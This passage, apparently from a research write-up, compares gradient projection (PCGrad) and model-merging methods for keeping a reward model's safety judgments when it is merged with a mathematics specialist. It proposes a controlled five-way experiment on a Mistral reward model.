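PCGrad needs a safety gradient, so it can protect safety only if the training data contain safety pairs. A fair test would compare it with ordinary training on the same data, at several proportions of safety pairs. Without that comparison, a developer could credit projection with an improvement that came from the added safety pairs.

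The merging methods, by contrast, can only preserve safety judgments that one of the original models already makes. The LLaMA-2 reward model in *DogeRM* was already poor at judging safety, so even a perfect merge would not have made it good at this. The Mistral reward model in the same paper is a better starting point for an experiment.

LED-Merging and ReasonAny would also need some adaptation for reward models. A developer could score how much each of a reward model's weights matters for safety using the Bradley–Terry loss on safety pairs. But a mathematics specialist has no scalar head, so the developer would have to score its weights using its loss on written solutions, and the two sets of scores might not be comparable. Adding full task vectors is simpler, and it beat averaging in Li and colleagues' merges with a vision model, though they did not test safety.

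More elaborate merging may also bring little benefit if the two task vectors barely overlap. In McClendon's experiment, the entries of the specialists' task vectors agreed in sign about as often as chance would predict, which is normal for nearly orthogonal vectors and leaves TIES with no consistent conflict to resolve.

A direct test on the Mistral reward model could compare five merges: plain averaging with the mathematics specialist, averaging after projection, adding both task vectors in full, LED-Merging, and averaging with the base model to control for dilution. The merging weights should give the first four merges similar mathematics scores. Otherwise, a method could look safer just because it transferred less mathematics.
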